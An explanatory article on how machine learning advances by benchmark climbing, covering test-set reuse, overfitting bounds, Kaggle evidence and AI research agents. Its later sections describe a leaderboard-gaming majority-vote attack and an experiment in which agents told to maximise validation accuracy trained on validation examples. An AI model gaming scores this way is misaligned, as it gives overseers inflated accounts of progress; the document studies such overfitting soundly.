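# Benchmark climbing by the machine learning field as a collective improvement loop

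## How a research field improves by climbing benchmarks

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following hand-written rules. For several decades, much of the field's progress has come from researchers trying to beat one another's scores on shared tests, called benchmarks. Benchmark climbing means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise its score. Researchers don't prove in advance that a change will help, and often they can't explain afterwards why it did.

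Thousands of people do this in parallel and build on each other's published work, which forms an improvement loop. The loop has run long enough to leave a record, and AI agents can now carry out its central step by themselves.

### What a benchmark consists of

MNIST, for example, is a collection of handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced in 1998. Each item is a 28-by-28-pixel grey image labelled with the digit it shows. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, researchers usually train a model on 60,000 of the images, the training set, and score it on the other 10,000, the test set, which they keep out of training. The separation matters because a model can get every training image right by memorising it, so only new images show whether it can read handwriting.

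Researchers make many choices before the final test, such as how large the model should be and how long to train it. Judging those choices on the test set would let the test set shape the model, so a separate validation set is used to compare candidates during development. A university lecture by mlfoundations (2021) presents this split into training, validation and test data as the ideal workflow. In practice, many benchmarks provide only training and test data, and researchers often just look at the test score to see whether an idea worked.

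A benchmark consists of a fixed task, its data, a metric and a rule for comparing systems. The metric turns a model's answers into a number; for MNIST, it is the percentage of digits misread. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their benchmark scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) counts the leaderboard as part of the benchmark, but the two can exist separately, and researchers shared test data long before anyone posted rankings. LeCun kept an informal leaderboard for MNIST on his personal website. In February 1999, its error rates ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for an elaborate neural network. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy (0.13% error), which leaves so little room for improvement that MNIST no longer separates good systems from better ones, a condition researchers call saturation.

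A benchmark score is an indirect measure of the ability its builders want to test, which for MNIST is reading handwriting. In the older data from which LeCun's group made MNIST, the training digits came from census employees and the test digits from high-school students. The group mixed the two sources so that the training and test sets would have the same blend of handwriting. This made comparisons cleaner, but it also means that a high MNIST score is weak evidence that a model can read the handwriting of other populations.

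### The steps of the loop

On a benchmark that many groups share, work proceeds in a cycle:

1. A researcher takes the best published method and proposes a change to it, such as a new kind of layer or a different training schedule.
2. The researcher trains the changed model on the training set and settles its details on the validation set.
3. The researcher runs the finished model on the test set and computes its score with the benchmark's metric.
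4. If the score beats the previous best, the researcher publishes the method and takes the top place on the leaderboard.
5. Other groups copy what won.
6. The new best method becomes the starting point, and the cycle returns to step 1.

Publication depends heavily on the comparison in step 4. A new algorithm earns acceptance largely by outscoring the state of the art, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the "iron rule" of the field, a phrase they take from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. According to *Datasets*, the rule also lowers the barriers to entry. Many prominent findings bypass peer review, because people in the field accept a good enough score as sufficient evidence.

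The loop selects ideas at least as much as it produces them. The Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2009, offered a million dollars for better predictions of how customers would rate films. It made matrix factorisation well known. This technique describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from the two lists. Researchers had proposed it for films in 1998 and a related technique for search in 1990, but the contest's leaderboard provided the first clear evidence that it beat the methods popular at the time.

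### From funding audits to hourly tests

Shared test data go back to the early 1960s, when Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Highleyman offered copies by mail for the cost of reproduction and shipping. Orr and Kang (2024) recount in *AI as a Sport* that Bledsoe, a researcher at another laboratory, trained his program on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on the remaining ten, probably the first documented split between training and test data. The shared cards also exposed inflated claims. A method that had scored 78.4% accuracy for Bledsoe and Browning scored only 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced it on their own data.

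The loop became an institution because of a funding problem. By the mid-1980s, American agencies had grown wary of artificial intelligence, which had delivered far less than it promised. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, restarted funding for speech recognition. Under the new programme, every group would work on the same precisely defined task, and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would prepare the data and score the results. One product was TIMIT, a set of recordings with ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, already split into training and test data. A prototype was released on CD-ROM in December 1988.

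Researchers disliked the arrangement at first, and some compared it to being back in first grade. Wayne wanted an audit that would show funders whether their money bought progress, but researchers also came to use the evaluations to guide their own work. The computational linguist Kenneth Church recalled, in a passage reproduced in *Datasets*, that people who had objected to being tested twice a year began to evaluate themselves every hour. He called this hill climbing, which means taking a small step, checking whether it leads upward, and taking another from there. Twice-yearly scores would have been too infrequent for this. Some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. In 1992 DARPA and NIST extended the format to text search with an annual conference, TREC.

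The Netflix Prize added public competition. Netflix held back about three million ratings, using half for a running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner. Over nearly three years, 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions.

### ImageNet, 2010 to 2017

The best-known example of this loop is the contest built on ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that crowdworkers labelled with nouns. Its creators held the contest yearly from 2010, using a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. From 2012, the validation and test data consisted of 150,000 further photographs (ImageNet, 2017). The usual metric was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right category was not among the five a system named. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the organisers' figures for the whole period.

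| Year | Winning top-5 error | Entries in the whole contest |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28% | 35 |
| 2011 | 26% | 15 |
| 2012 | 16% | 29 |
| 2013 | 12% | 81 |
| 2014 | 7% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 115 |

The categories changed somewhat before 2012. The organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), confirms that the data stayed fixed from then on, so the later rows can be compared directly.

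Histories of the field dwell on 2012, when a University of Toronto team won with AlexNet, a deep neural network, and cut the error by ten percentage points in a year. The table also shows large gains after that. According to the exact figures in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the error fell from 28.2% to 16.4% up to and including AlexNet, a factor of 1.7, and then to 2.25% by 2017, a factor of about seven. The later gains came from networks that other groups developed along the same general lines, and the number of entries nearly tripled in the year after AlexNet won. This copying and refining is step 5 of the loop, and on this benchmark it removed a larger share of the remaining error than AlexNet did.

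The organisers estimated the human error rate on this test at 5.1%, based on 1,500 of the test images. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a lower rate, 4.94%, in February 2015, although *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet, which won later that year, with being the first to beat the human rate. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. It explained that people make many of their errors because they cannot tell 120 breeds of dog apart or do not know that a category exists, whereas the network still failed on pictures that any person would find easy, particularly where the answer depended on context.

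### GLUE and SuperGLUE, 2018 to 2021

Language research got a comparable contest in 2018 with GLUE, a set of English tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether one follows from the other. A system's overall score is its average across the tasks. The human baseline was 87.1, which models soon exceeded. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) analysed a copy of the leaderboard in which the human baseline ranked sixteenth and the leading model, DeBERTa, scored 90.8.

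By then researchers already had a harder successor, *SuperGLUE* (2019), released in May 2019 with eight main tasks. The best system tested in the paper trailed people by nearly 20 points on average, and by 35 points on a task of working out what a pronoun refers to. The paper predicted that such gaps would be challenging to close. The average gap closed in less than twenty months. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that a version of its model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored 89.9 on December 29, 2020, against 89.8 for people. On January 6, 2021, a combination of several DeBERTa models led the ranking with 90.3. The paper credits the final improvement mainly to making the model larger.

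The single model led people by a tenth of a point on average, but it outscored them on only three of the eight tasks. It fell short on the other five, including the pronoun task, where it scored 95.9 and people scored 100. Its average was higher because of one reading-comprehension task with several correct answers per question, where it beat a low human baseline by about nine points. The ranking also depended on how the scores were averaged. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* recomputed it with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven performance, and included two diagnostic tests that the official average leaves out. By that method, the combined DeBERTa system scored 87.6 and people scored 88.7. The gap fell from nearly 20 points to about zero under either method, but the claim that machines had overtaken people depends on the averaging method the benchmark's designers chose.

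### In what sense the field improves itself

The field improved itself to the extent that each round of the loop built on the products of the last. These included software and trained networks as well as the winning idea. Software developed around ImageNet made each new experiment easier and faster to run. Researchers adapted networks already trained on ImageNet to other tasks instead of starting from scratch. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that several widely used techniques first appeared in ImageNet entries, and that residual networks, the idea behind ResNet, spread from there into other AI systems.

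Human researchers designed ResNet's successor. They read the results, formed a view of why a method had won, and decided what to try next, and their ability to do this did not grow with the scores. In the stronger sense of self-improvement, the system that gets better also does the improving, so gains could compound. In benchmark climbing, the gains reach researchers only through better tools, and how much those tools speed up research is a separate empirical question.

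People also chose what would count as better. Of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, 118 are breeds of dog. Computer vision researchers at the time wanted to get better at telling many similar categories apart, though nobody has fully explained the exact selection. When GLUE grew too easy, researchers wrote SuperGLUE. Nothing inside the loop makes that kind of decision, so a system that only climbed benchmarks would have kept gaining tenths of a point on GLUE.

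### Hardt's puzzle

Round after round of this cycle consults the same test set, and statisticians had warned against exactly that. Their reason lies in what a test score estimates. For a model f and a test set of n items, each with an input x and a right answer y, the score is the average error on those items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong a single answer is. A researcher usually cares about the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over everything the same source of data could produce. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the measured error is a sound guide to the expected error if the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Reusing the test data threatens their independence from the model. Once a researcher has used test scores to choose the next change,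 the model depends on the test set, even if it never trained on a test item.

Test-set overfitting occurs when a score rises because choices fitted the particular test items, so that it would not rise on fresh items of the same kind. Suppose 1,000 programs answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. They average 50 right answers, but the best of them will probably get somewhere in the mid-sixties. Anyone who publishes only that result has a record score from a method that is no better than chance. Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook already described the long-run version of this problem as "training on the testing data". Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's standard text advised keeping the test set in a vault and bringing it out only at the end of the analysis.

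Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". More than 15,000 papers have reported results on one of his examples, CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and each paper had many unreported trials behind it. ImageNet supported real improvements for nearly a decade under fierce competition, even though the textbook rules imply that scores on such heavily used tests should have lost their meaning long ago. When researchers later collected fresh test images, absolute scores dropped but the ranking of models largely held.

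Hardt argues that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked, since climbing leaderboards has been the main way the field advances. He calls this an observation made in hindsight more than a scientific lesson, and the caution is warranted. Computers grew faster and data more plentiful over the same years, and there is no second machine learning field that worked without shared tests to compare against. The closest comparison is the period before Highleyman's punch cards, when each laboratory graded its own work. The drop from 78.4% to 19.6% is good evidence that shared data catch false claims, but weaker evidence of how much later progress depended on benchmarks. The puzzle establishes the narrower point that a procedure that broke the accepted rule of statistical testing did not fail in the way the rule predicted.

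### The same loop with an agent in it

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, released *autoresearch* (2026), a small program that hands the loop to a research agent, an AI system that proposes, codes, runs and judges machine learning experiments. The agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. Only three files matter. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation, and the agent may not change it. The second holds the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything there, from the architecture to the size of the training batches. The human user writes and revises the third, a page of instructions in plain English.

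The agent edits the training file, trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. A lower figure means better prediction. If the figure falls, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries something else. At about twelve experiments an hour, the agent can run roughly a hundred overnight.

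The pattern works for any task with a fast automatic score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026) applies it to identifying and splitting up Quran verses in speech transcripts. The agent must test one idea per experiment and save the code before measuring it. If the score doesn't improve, the agent resets the code to the previous version. It stops when the budget runs out or after about 15 experiments without a gain.

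Karpathy's version of the six-step human loop reduces publishing and copying to saving a file. It also drops a safeguard, since the documentation describes a validation set but no separate test set, and the agent therefore reports the same score it uses to choose its changes. The five-minute limit makes results depend on the machine, so users with different hardware cannot compare their scores, as Wayne's programme was designed to let researchers do in 1986.

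Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good model designs that large companies had used for years. AutoML systems tend to pick their next trial by random variation or by imitating evolution, whereas Karpathy's agent is a language model that can read research papers, form a hypothesis and write arbitrary code to test it. The two methods therefore differ in step 1, the proposal, which had been the human contribution. Kahn also explains that the agent is not improving itself, because it tunes a different, much smaller model and doesn't change its own training. Karpathy still expects the leading laboratories to adopt the method, with swarms of agents tuning small models and passing the most promising ideas up to larger ones. He wants the next version to work like a whole research community rather than a single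 doctoral student, as the present one does.

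## Why reusing the same test set did little harm

Test-set overfitting can build up gradually. Suppose a team trains two versions of an image classifier, and the second gets 12 more of 10,000 test pictures right than the first. Part of that lead may come from a better method, and part from the chance selection of test pictures. The team keeps the second version and builds the next one from it. After a few hundred rounds, the score includes many small gains from luck that would not carry over to new pictures.

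Probability theory gives an upper limit on this false gain. The limit depends heavily on whether the researchers fixed their models in advance or chose each one after seeing earlier scores.

### Models fixed in advance

Suppose researchers write down k models before anyone looks at the test set. For one such model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the score on n items will miss the model's expected error by more than ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). With k models there are k chances of being misled. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the sum of those chances:

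P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

If δ is the failure probability that the researchers are willing to accept, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the error bound:

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

For a two-class test with n = 50,000 items, k = 500 models and δ = 0.05, 2k/δ is 20,000, its natural logarithm is 9.9, and ε = √(9.9/100,000), which is about 0.01. With 95% confidence, all 500 scores lie within one percentage point of their true values. The margin for a single model would be 0.6 points, so testing the other 499 widens it by only 0.4 points. The margin depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so widening it to two points would take nearly six quadrillion models.

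### Models chosen from earlier scores

In benchmark climbing, the second model depends on how the first one scored. Hoeffding's inequality requires a model that is independent of the test items, so it no longer covers the second model. One way to repair the argument is to allow for every model the researcher might have submitted under any possible sequence of scores. A test of n items can return n + 1 scores, so after k − 1 scores there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible models (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*).

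When this count replaces k in the formula, the logarithm grows in proportion to k. The possible error is then of order √(k/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For the same test with 500 models, √(500/50,000) is 0.1, or 10 percentage points, compared with a fixed-model margin of one point. With 5,000 models, √(k/n) rises to 32 points, while the fixed-model margin is only 1.1 points.

The example is close to a real case, ImageNet, whose validation set has 50,000 pictures. AlexNet's cut to the winning ImageNet error in 2012 was also ten points. If the worst case had happened on ImageNet, overfitting to the test set could have produced an apparent advance of that size without any better method.

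Blum and Hardt give an attack that reaches this order on a two-class test. The attacker never looks at the test items:

1. Fill in k answer sheets at random.
2. Submit each sheet and note its score.
3. Throw away every sheet that got fewer than half of the answers right.
4. For each item, choose the answer that most of the remaining sheets gave, and submit the result.

A surviving sheet did slightly better than chance on these particular items, typically by a fraction of 1/√n, so its answer to any one item is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The majority vote combines these small advantages, and its own advantage over chance grows with the square root of the number of sheets.

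The figure of 10 points gives the scale of the danger, but the constant matters, and this particular attack gains much less. With 50,000 items, a normal approximation puts its gain at about 2 points for 500 sheets and about 7 points for 5,000. Ordinary selection, which submits the best of the random sheets, would gain 0.7 and 0.8 points. The attack's gain grows with √k, where k is the number of sheets, while the gain from ordinary selection hardly grows at all.

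Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on the scoring system of Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions. They used 12,000 random labels and based the public leaderboard on 4,000 of them. The final answer sheet scored well above chance on the leaderboard but got only about half of the other 8,000 labels right. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was far too fine to stop the attack. The attacker didn't need to know which labels counted towards the leaderboard.

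Mania and colleagues point out that the attack resembles a practice in ImageNet research. Although researchers didn't submit random answer sheets, they often combined several models that had scored well on the test data and took a vote among their predictions. The worst case was therefore close enough to normal research that nobody could dismiss it without checking.

### New pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

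A direct check is to run old models on new test items. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used benchmarks, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They repeated the original procedures for building the test sets as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew new pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the old ones, and two graduate students on the team labelled them, as students had labelled the originals. For ImageNet, they rebuilt the validation set, because most papers had developed and tested their models on it. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period and gave crowdworkers the original instructions. The new sets held 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, enough to measure accuracy to within about one percentage point.

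The team then ran models from a decade of research on both the old and new pictures. Every model was less accurate on the new ones, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy as the share of pictures for which the model's first choice is right.

| Benchmark | Model | Old pictures | New pictures | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
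| CIFAR-10 | Random features (before deep networks) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (before deep networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
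| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90% by the more lenient top-5 measure, a loss equal to about five years of progress. Random sampling cannot explain a gap that large with 10,000 pictures. The two remaining possible explanations are that researchers fitted their choices to the old pictures or that the new pictures are harder.

Recht and colleagues separated these by comparing models. If repeated testing had inflated the scores, the newest models should have dropped furthest, because they had inherited the most rounds of selection on the old pictures. In fact the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracy well from the old one:

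CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A slope above one means each point of accuracy gained on the old pictures came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. The researchers conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they filled a test set with only the easiest pictures from their candidate pool, the models recovered their original ImageNet accuracy almost exactly.

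The slope is weaker evidence than the preserved order. A model near the ceiling has fewer points to lose on harder pictures, so its accuracy would drop less whether nobody had overfitted or the newest models had overfitted a little. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the oldest, a random-features model, less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The newest models could therefore have a small false gain that the slope doesn't reveal. Any such gain would have to be small, because the best model's accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, and harder pictures must account for some of that.

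ImageNet gives cleaner evidence on this point. Fisher vectors, a technique from before deep networks, lost 11.0 points, and the best model lost 10.7. The years of competition between them did not visibly change the size of the drop. Mania and colleagues mention a similar check on MNIST, for which Yadav and Bottou released new test digits and found no overfitting. All of these checks use new items of the same kind as the old ones, so they cannot detect whether a model gets the right answers by a shortcut.

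### More than a hundred Kaggle contests

Kaggle's records allow a comparison that isn't complicated by harder items. Kaggle splits each test set as the Netflix Prize did, into a public part for the running leaderboard and a private part that decides the winner. Contestants submit answers for both parts without knowing which items belong to which, and they see their private scores only at the end. If the host divided the items at random, public scores that systematically exceed private ones are a sign of test-set overfitting.

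*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The scores agreed closely in most contests. The highest-scoring submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect on accuracy was usually less than one percentage point.

One of the largest contests, to predict which insurance policy a customer would buy, drew 24,532 submissions and had 59,657 items in the public part of its test set. If all the submissions had been fixed in advance, the bound at 95% confidence would be 1.1 points. For adaptive choices, √(k/n) gives 64 points. Among the top tenth of submissions, the public score overstated the private one by about a point, close to the bound for fixed models, even though contestants watched the leaderboard and revised their models in response.

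The exceptions mostly had flawed test sets. One contest used recordings of brain activity from only seven people, and the host had divided the items by person. Others had a few hundred test items or fewer. The authors suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for contests scored by accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later study of the platform's first fifteen years, also finds that public and private scores generally rise together, although both vary considerably.

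A small test set remains risky even under the favourable formula. By 2024, the ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Its organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. The bound is already 25 points for 10,000 models fixed in advance and 100 items, so the theory gives little assurance however the contestants chose their models.

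Kaggle also discourages inflated scores more than academic benchmarks do. It limits how often a team may submit, and contestants know that an inflated public score won't win the prize. An author who reports a record on ImageNet doesn't face a check against a private score. Roelofs and colleagues nevertheless doubt that limits on reuse do much for reliability, and they worry more about differences between the test data and later data. The rebuilt ImageNet set supports that view, since the small change in its pictures lowered every model's accuracy by more than Kaggle contestants typically lost to overfitting.

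### Why ordinary research stayed away from the worst case

The worst-case bound comes from counting every model a researcher might have submitted, up to (n + 1)^(k−1) of them. If the researcher's real choices cover far fewer distinct models, using that smaller number in the formula for fixed models gives a smaller bound. Most explanations researchers have proposed are reasons why this number is small.

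Blum and Hardt's explanation relies on the Ladder, a scoring rule they designed. A leaderboard that follows this rule publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, and the contestant learns only that the attempt fell short. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.01 the best score can improve about 100 times at most, however many models people submit. A list of when those improvements happened and how large they were is enough to reconstruct everything the contestant learned. Because the list is short, there are few possible versions of it, so the feedback can lead to only a few possible models.

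The Ladder guarantees an accurate figure only for the best model so far. The error in that figure is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). For n = 50,000 items and k = 500 models, this is 7 points with constants left out, hardly better than the 10 points from the worst-case bound, √(k/n). At 50,000 models, the worst-case bound rises to 100 points, too large to be informative, while the Ladder's rises only to 7.6. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that still lets contestants overfit the leaderboard severely when the test set is small.

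Few benchmarks have adopted the Ladder, but Blum and Hardt argue that researchers may follow something like it by habit. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model is well above the old best is in effect running the Ladder by hand. This only partly describes what researchers do, because they also see every score in full, and many papers have claimed a record on a lead of a few tenths of a point, which the Ladder's margin would have suppressed. Zrnic and Hardt propose a related explanation, that researchers have limited memory. The majority-vote attack needs the scores of all k answer sheets, but people build mostly on recent results.

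Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models pair by pair and measured how often both models were right or both were wrong about the same picture. Given the models' accuracies, they would have agreed on 62% of pictures if their mistakes were independent, but they agreed on 85%. All 66 models classified the same 27.8% of pictures correctly, and all 66 misclassified another 4.7%.

Similar models make overfitting harder because chance affects their scores in similar ways. If the test set happens to contain many pictures that suit one network, it will suit a close relative about equally well, so testing the relative gives the researcher little extra opportunity to select a lucky score. Researchers calculated how many models fixed in advance could be tested on the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures with every score staying within one point of the truth, at 95% confidence. Even without similarity,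 an exact calculation for models of typical accuracy permits 257,397, while the more cautious simple formula above permits about 550. Taking similarity into account raises the exact figure roughly fourfold. It rises to about 100 million under the further assumption that models agree on a set of easy pictures and make independent mistakes on the rest.

These numbers are for models fixed in advance, so they don't settle the adaptive case by themselves. The paper also proves a bound for adaptive choices, which improves if a small set of models can stand in for everything the researcher might have submitted. Nobody can list all the networks a human researcher would have tried if the scores had been different. As partial evidence, the paper examines an automated, adaptive search for network designs on CIFAR-10. The search's 20 best designs agreed on 97.6% of pictures.

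Having many classes may also limit the harm. In a two-class test, a random answer is right half the time, and a score slightly above half gives some information about the hidden labels. With 1,000 classes, a random answer is right once in a thousand tries, so the attacker's random sheets provide very little information to combine by voting. Mania and colleagues credit Feldman, Frostig and Hardt with evidence that this protects real benchmarks. The explanation fits ImageNet well and CIFAR-10 less well, and it cannot explain why reuse did little harm in two-class Kaggle contests, such as one on telling dogs from cats.

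The remaining explanation is that successful methods have short descriptions. A researcher may have run thousands of experiments, but the resulting method is often a handful of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters), a learning rate and a way of distorting the training pictures. In 2021, Arora and Zhang proposed measuring overfitting by the length of the description a referee would need to rebuild the model. The referee knows the field but has learned nothing that could have leaked from the test set. If a description of 100 yes-or-no choices is enough, at most 2^100 models are possible. The bound depends on the natural logarithm of that number, which is only 69, so for 50,000 items the bound is 2.7 points.

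### Testing short descriptions on research agents

Few people could serve as Arora and Zhang's referee, because an expert in image classification has also seen years of ImageNet scores. Research agents can come closer, because a fresh copy has no memory of what an earlier copy did. Bertran, Roth and Wu used this to test the idea in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026).

They gave three roles to separate copies of Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. The explorer ran the same kind of loop as Karpathy's agent, for up to several hundred iterations. A compressor then read the record of the search and summarised the winning method in at most 32 or 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A reproducer had to rebuild the model from only this summary, the training data and some starter code, without seeing the explorer's code or any validation data.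 The researchers also kept a holdout set that no agent could see.

The eight datasets included CIFAR-10, ImageNet, census records, film reviews and Wikipedia text, and the tasks included image generation and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The explorer's validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight, with no visible overfitting after several hundred rounds of adaptive search.

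The researchers saved a checkpoint each time the explorer set a new best score, 41 in all. The reproducer matched the explorer on 38 of them with 32-token summaries, and on the same number with 64 tokens. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. In a separate test on Wikipedia text, the explorer made about 30 changes to the default settings of a small language model. A 16-token summary was enough to reproduce its performance. The results collapsed only at 8 tokens, when the compressor had to leave out settings such as the batch size.

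The standard for "matched" was generous. A reproducer passed if its score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms, which is nearly 5 points for a model with 94% accuracy. Reproducers given a blank summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, but that was still 79.2% on the census task and 91.1% on film reviews. The best models in a companion experiment reached about 81.9% and 94.3%, respectively. A blank summary would have passed on both datasets, so the eight passes there are weak evidence. The passes on tasks where the search made larger gains are more informative.

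The mathematical guarantee for the summaries is also weak. With 5,000 validation items and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula allows an error of about 20 points for a 32-token summary. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it counts every possible string of tokens, while the compressor writes in a narrow technical shorthand.

Their second experiment gives a stronger guarantee. After each attempt, the explorer learned only whether the new model had beaten the best one so far, as in a simplified Ladder. On all eight datasets, it did as well on the holdout data as an explorer that saw full scores, or slightly better. This supports Blum and Hardt's guess about habit, at least for agents. In the ordinary runs, the explorer evidently gained little from seeing exact scores.

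The possible records of yes-or-no answers are few enough to count. The researchers allowed 50 attempts and stopped after seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 attempts in about 14 million ways. With that count and 5,000 items, the formula for fixed models gives a margin of 4.7 points at the seventh improvement. A sharper calculation for the five classification datasets reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points. Some later models beat earlier ones by more than these margins, so the agents had made real progress by a standard that allows for adaptive choice. Even with such a guarantee for the whole run, an agent can still mistake random variation for progress at a single step.

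The researchers also tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorer to maximise validation accuracy by any means, and gave it direct access to the validation examples and their labels. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 pictures to 200 and made 10% of the labels wrong. Under these conditions 38 of 102 checkpoints overfitted, meaning that the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents overfitted by training on the validation examples.

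Fresh reproducers with 128-token summaries could not recover these false gains. They fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the 64 others. A failed reproduction may therefore be a useful sign of overfitting for someone who has no holdout data. But training on the validation examples is the crudest way to overfit, and the experiment doesn't show whether failed reproductions would also reveal the gradual buildup of chance gains that the textbooks warned about. It also changed the instructions and the access together, so it doesn't show how much the aggressive wording contributed.

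Pretraining may weaken the main results, because every bound in the paper assumes that information about the validation data reaches the final model only through the short summary or the yes-or-no answers. Claude was trained on a vast amount of text before the experiment, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are old, public and widely discussed. If it had memorised parts of the validation data, that knowledge would bypass both restrictions. Bertran and colleagues reply that the explorer improved gradually instead of starting with its best model, and that very short summaries did fail. They concede that this does not fully resolve the concern, and that data collected after Claude's training would be a better test.

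A milder form of the problem can occur without memorised pictures. The shorthand in the summaries works because Claude's training already covered which network designs and settings do well, and the field learned some of that by climbing these same benchmarks. Unlike Arora and Zhang's ideal referee, the reproducer may have been trained on the results of earlier test-set reuse, which would make its descriptions look shorter than they should. The gene-expression task is the best check on both worries because the researchers generated its data artificially. On that task, a blank summary produced 61.8% accuracy on average, and the best model in the yes-or-no experiment reached 74.9%. The 32-token summaries passed at all four checkpoints, but four checkpoints on one artificial dataset are limited evidence for a general conclusion.

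## Telling real improvements from noise

The leader of a busy leaderboard has usually beaten many rivals by a small margin, and part of that margin is luck. The highest of several noisy scores is, on average, too high. This can happen in a single round of testing, whereas test-set overfitting builds up over many rounds of looking at the same items.

### The best of twenty equal methods

Suppose that 20 methods would each classify exactly 90% of all possible pictures correctly, and that researchers test each method once, on its own 10,000 pictures. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

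SE = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003

or 0.3 percentage points. A method chosen in advance will score 90% on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 will lie about 1.87 standard errors above that, so the winner will score about 90.56%. It looks 0.56 points better than it is. It will also lead the runner-up by 0.14 points on average, enough to claim a record, even though all 20 methods are equally good.

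This false gain grows slowly with the number of methods, to 0.75 points for 100 methods and 0.97 for 1,000. Test set size matters more. If each method were tested on 1,000 pictures, the best of 20 would score about 1.8 points too high.

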